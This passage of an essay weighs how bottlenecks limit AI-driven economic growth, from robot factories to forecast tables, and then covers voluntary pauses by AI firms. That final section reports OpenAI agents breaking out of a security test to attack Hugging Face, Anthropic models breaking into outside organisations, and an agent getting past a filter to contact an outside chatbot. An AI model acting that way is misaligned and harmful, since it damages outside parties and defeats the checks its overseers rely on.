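In the formula, if ρ is −1 and coding became 2.8 times as fast while all the other work on a release stayed at the same speed, a 30 per cent rise in releases would imply that coding had been about 36 per cent of the work. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56 per cent. The calculation is rough, because 180 per cent is the top of a range and more activity isn't the same as more speed. Programmers may also have used AI to write code that didn't matter much. But if testing, design and finding customers limit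 software, which needs no physical construction, they probably limit other industries at least as much.

Electricity may be the wrong comparison, though. A factory owner had to rewire the building, but a machine that can work like a remote employee needs only an account on the firm's existing software. The machine could also help plan the reorganisation. New firms built around machines could take customers from old firms that refuse to change. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly where safety is critical but argues that it could still be more transformative than any earlier technology.

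Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for the AI that firms can buy now, which still makes mistakes that a person has to catch. It is weaker for the machines that premise 4 assumes, because many of the delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from the need for human supervision and human learning. A machine that needed neither would avoid those delays, but customers, courts and regulators would still cause others.

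### Machines that build factories

If machines could also do physical work, they could build whatever was in short supply. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times as fast as today's. Discover's *AI will drive explosive growth in the global economy* quotes their conclusion that it "seems plausible" once AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is unwarranted. They find it plausible mainly because an economy could then build its own workers.

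Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought call the physical version of this process an "industrial explosion" in their 2025 essay of that name. It could begin before there are many robots, with AI giving human workers step-by-step instructions. Robots would then take over the physical work, including building more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that such a system could double in size about once a year with roughly today's physical technology. They think much smaller machines, built molecule by molecule, could eventually double within days or weeks.

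There are now between four and five million industrial robots and about 3.5 billion human workers. If the number of robots doubled every year, there would be at least one for every worker in about a decade. But most industrial robots are arms that repeat one movement, and a population of robots can copy itself only if it can also make its own bearings, motors and chips. Advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which Jones uses as an example of a weak link.

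Heat would also become a problem. If the 19 trillion watts that people use doubled along with the factories, after six doublings the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar power would add less heat, since it uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, and factories could become more efficient or move into space. Even so, a yearly doubling on Earth could last for years but hardly for decades.

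The economists who stress weak links agree that growth would explode if machines did everything. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth depends on whether some tasks always need a person, such as comforting a confused patient through the night. If 5 per cent of tasks stay human, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Income becomes infinite in finite time if machines do every task, which probably means, as it did in Roodman's model, that something outside the equations would intervene.

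The timing depends on how fast automation proceeds. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 per cent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes.

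| Forecast | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | 2.5% by 2075 | 28 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | nearly 10% by 2040 | about 7.5 years |
| Bayesian Investor | at least 30% by 2040 | 2.6 years or less |
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories only | about 100% | 1 year |

None of these is as fast as the doubling every week or month that Hanson derived from past growth modes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to bottlenecks. Current growth figures can't settle the disagreement, because in Jones and Tonetti's slower scenario, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task. Robots would provide better evidence, such as how much of a new factory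 they can build without help and how long they take.

### Stopping on purpose

Bottlenecks may slow harm less than they slow progress. Thousands of things must go right to build a bank's computer system, but a thief needs only one weakness. Jones therefore thinks that weak links delay the benefits of AI while perhaps making its dangers arrive sooner. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 700 of them took part, and the attack lasted three days. A week after it ended, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source of the attack.

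After the attack, OpenAI deliberately slowed down. *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's own account, says it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. It released a new model the day after that post.

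OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would stop other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

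These decisions count against Vinge's argument that competition would make it impossible to stop. OpenAI gave up a release that was probably worth a lot of money, though no law required it to.

But the pauses were voluntary, and at least the early ones were short. If AI software doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, a two-week halt to all progress would have left it only about 7 per cent less efficient than without the pause. OpenAI also stopped only part of its work, and its rivals carried on. Google announced a new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, within days of OpenAI's broader pause.

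A longer slowdown would need rivals to agree. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, although his own company had delayed a model over safety. At the end of the month six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Anthropic had weakened its own policy in February. According to Semafor, it dropped a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

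The third test for a tipping point is about reversing a change, which takes more than a pause. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models, their computers and their staff's knowledge, so they could restart from where they stopped. To undo the change, they would have had to delete the models and find a way to prevent anyone from rebuilding them. Even deletion would achieve little for models that anyone can download, because other people have copies.

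As far as anyone can tell, the pauses also came before the loop of machine research could sustain itself. They show that a company can stop at that stage, but they don't show that it could stop later, when each week of delay might mean giving up much more.

Giving up AI would also get harder as the rest of the economy adapts to it. A factory that had just bought its first electric motor could easily return to steam, but twenty years later it had no shafts, no boiler and nobody who knew how to run one. If about a fifth of US firms now use AI, and most of those only for a small part of their work, nearly all of them could still manage without it. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would keep this true for longer.
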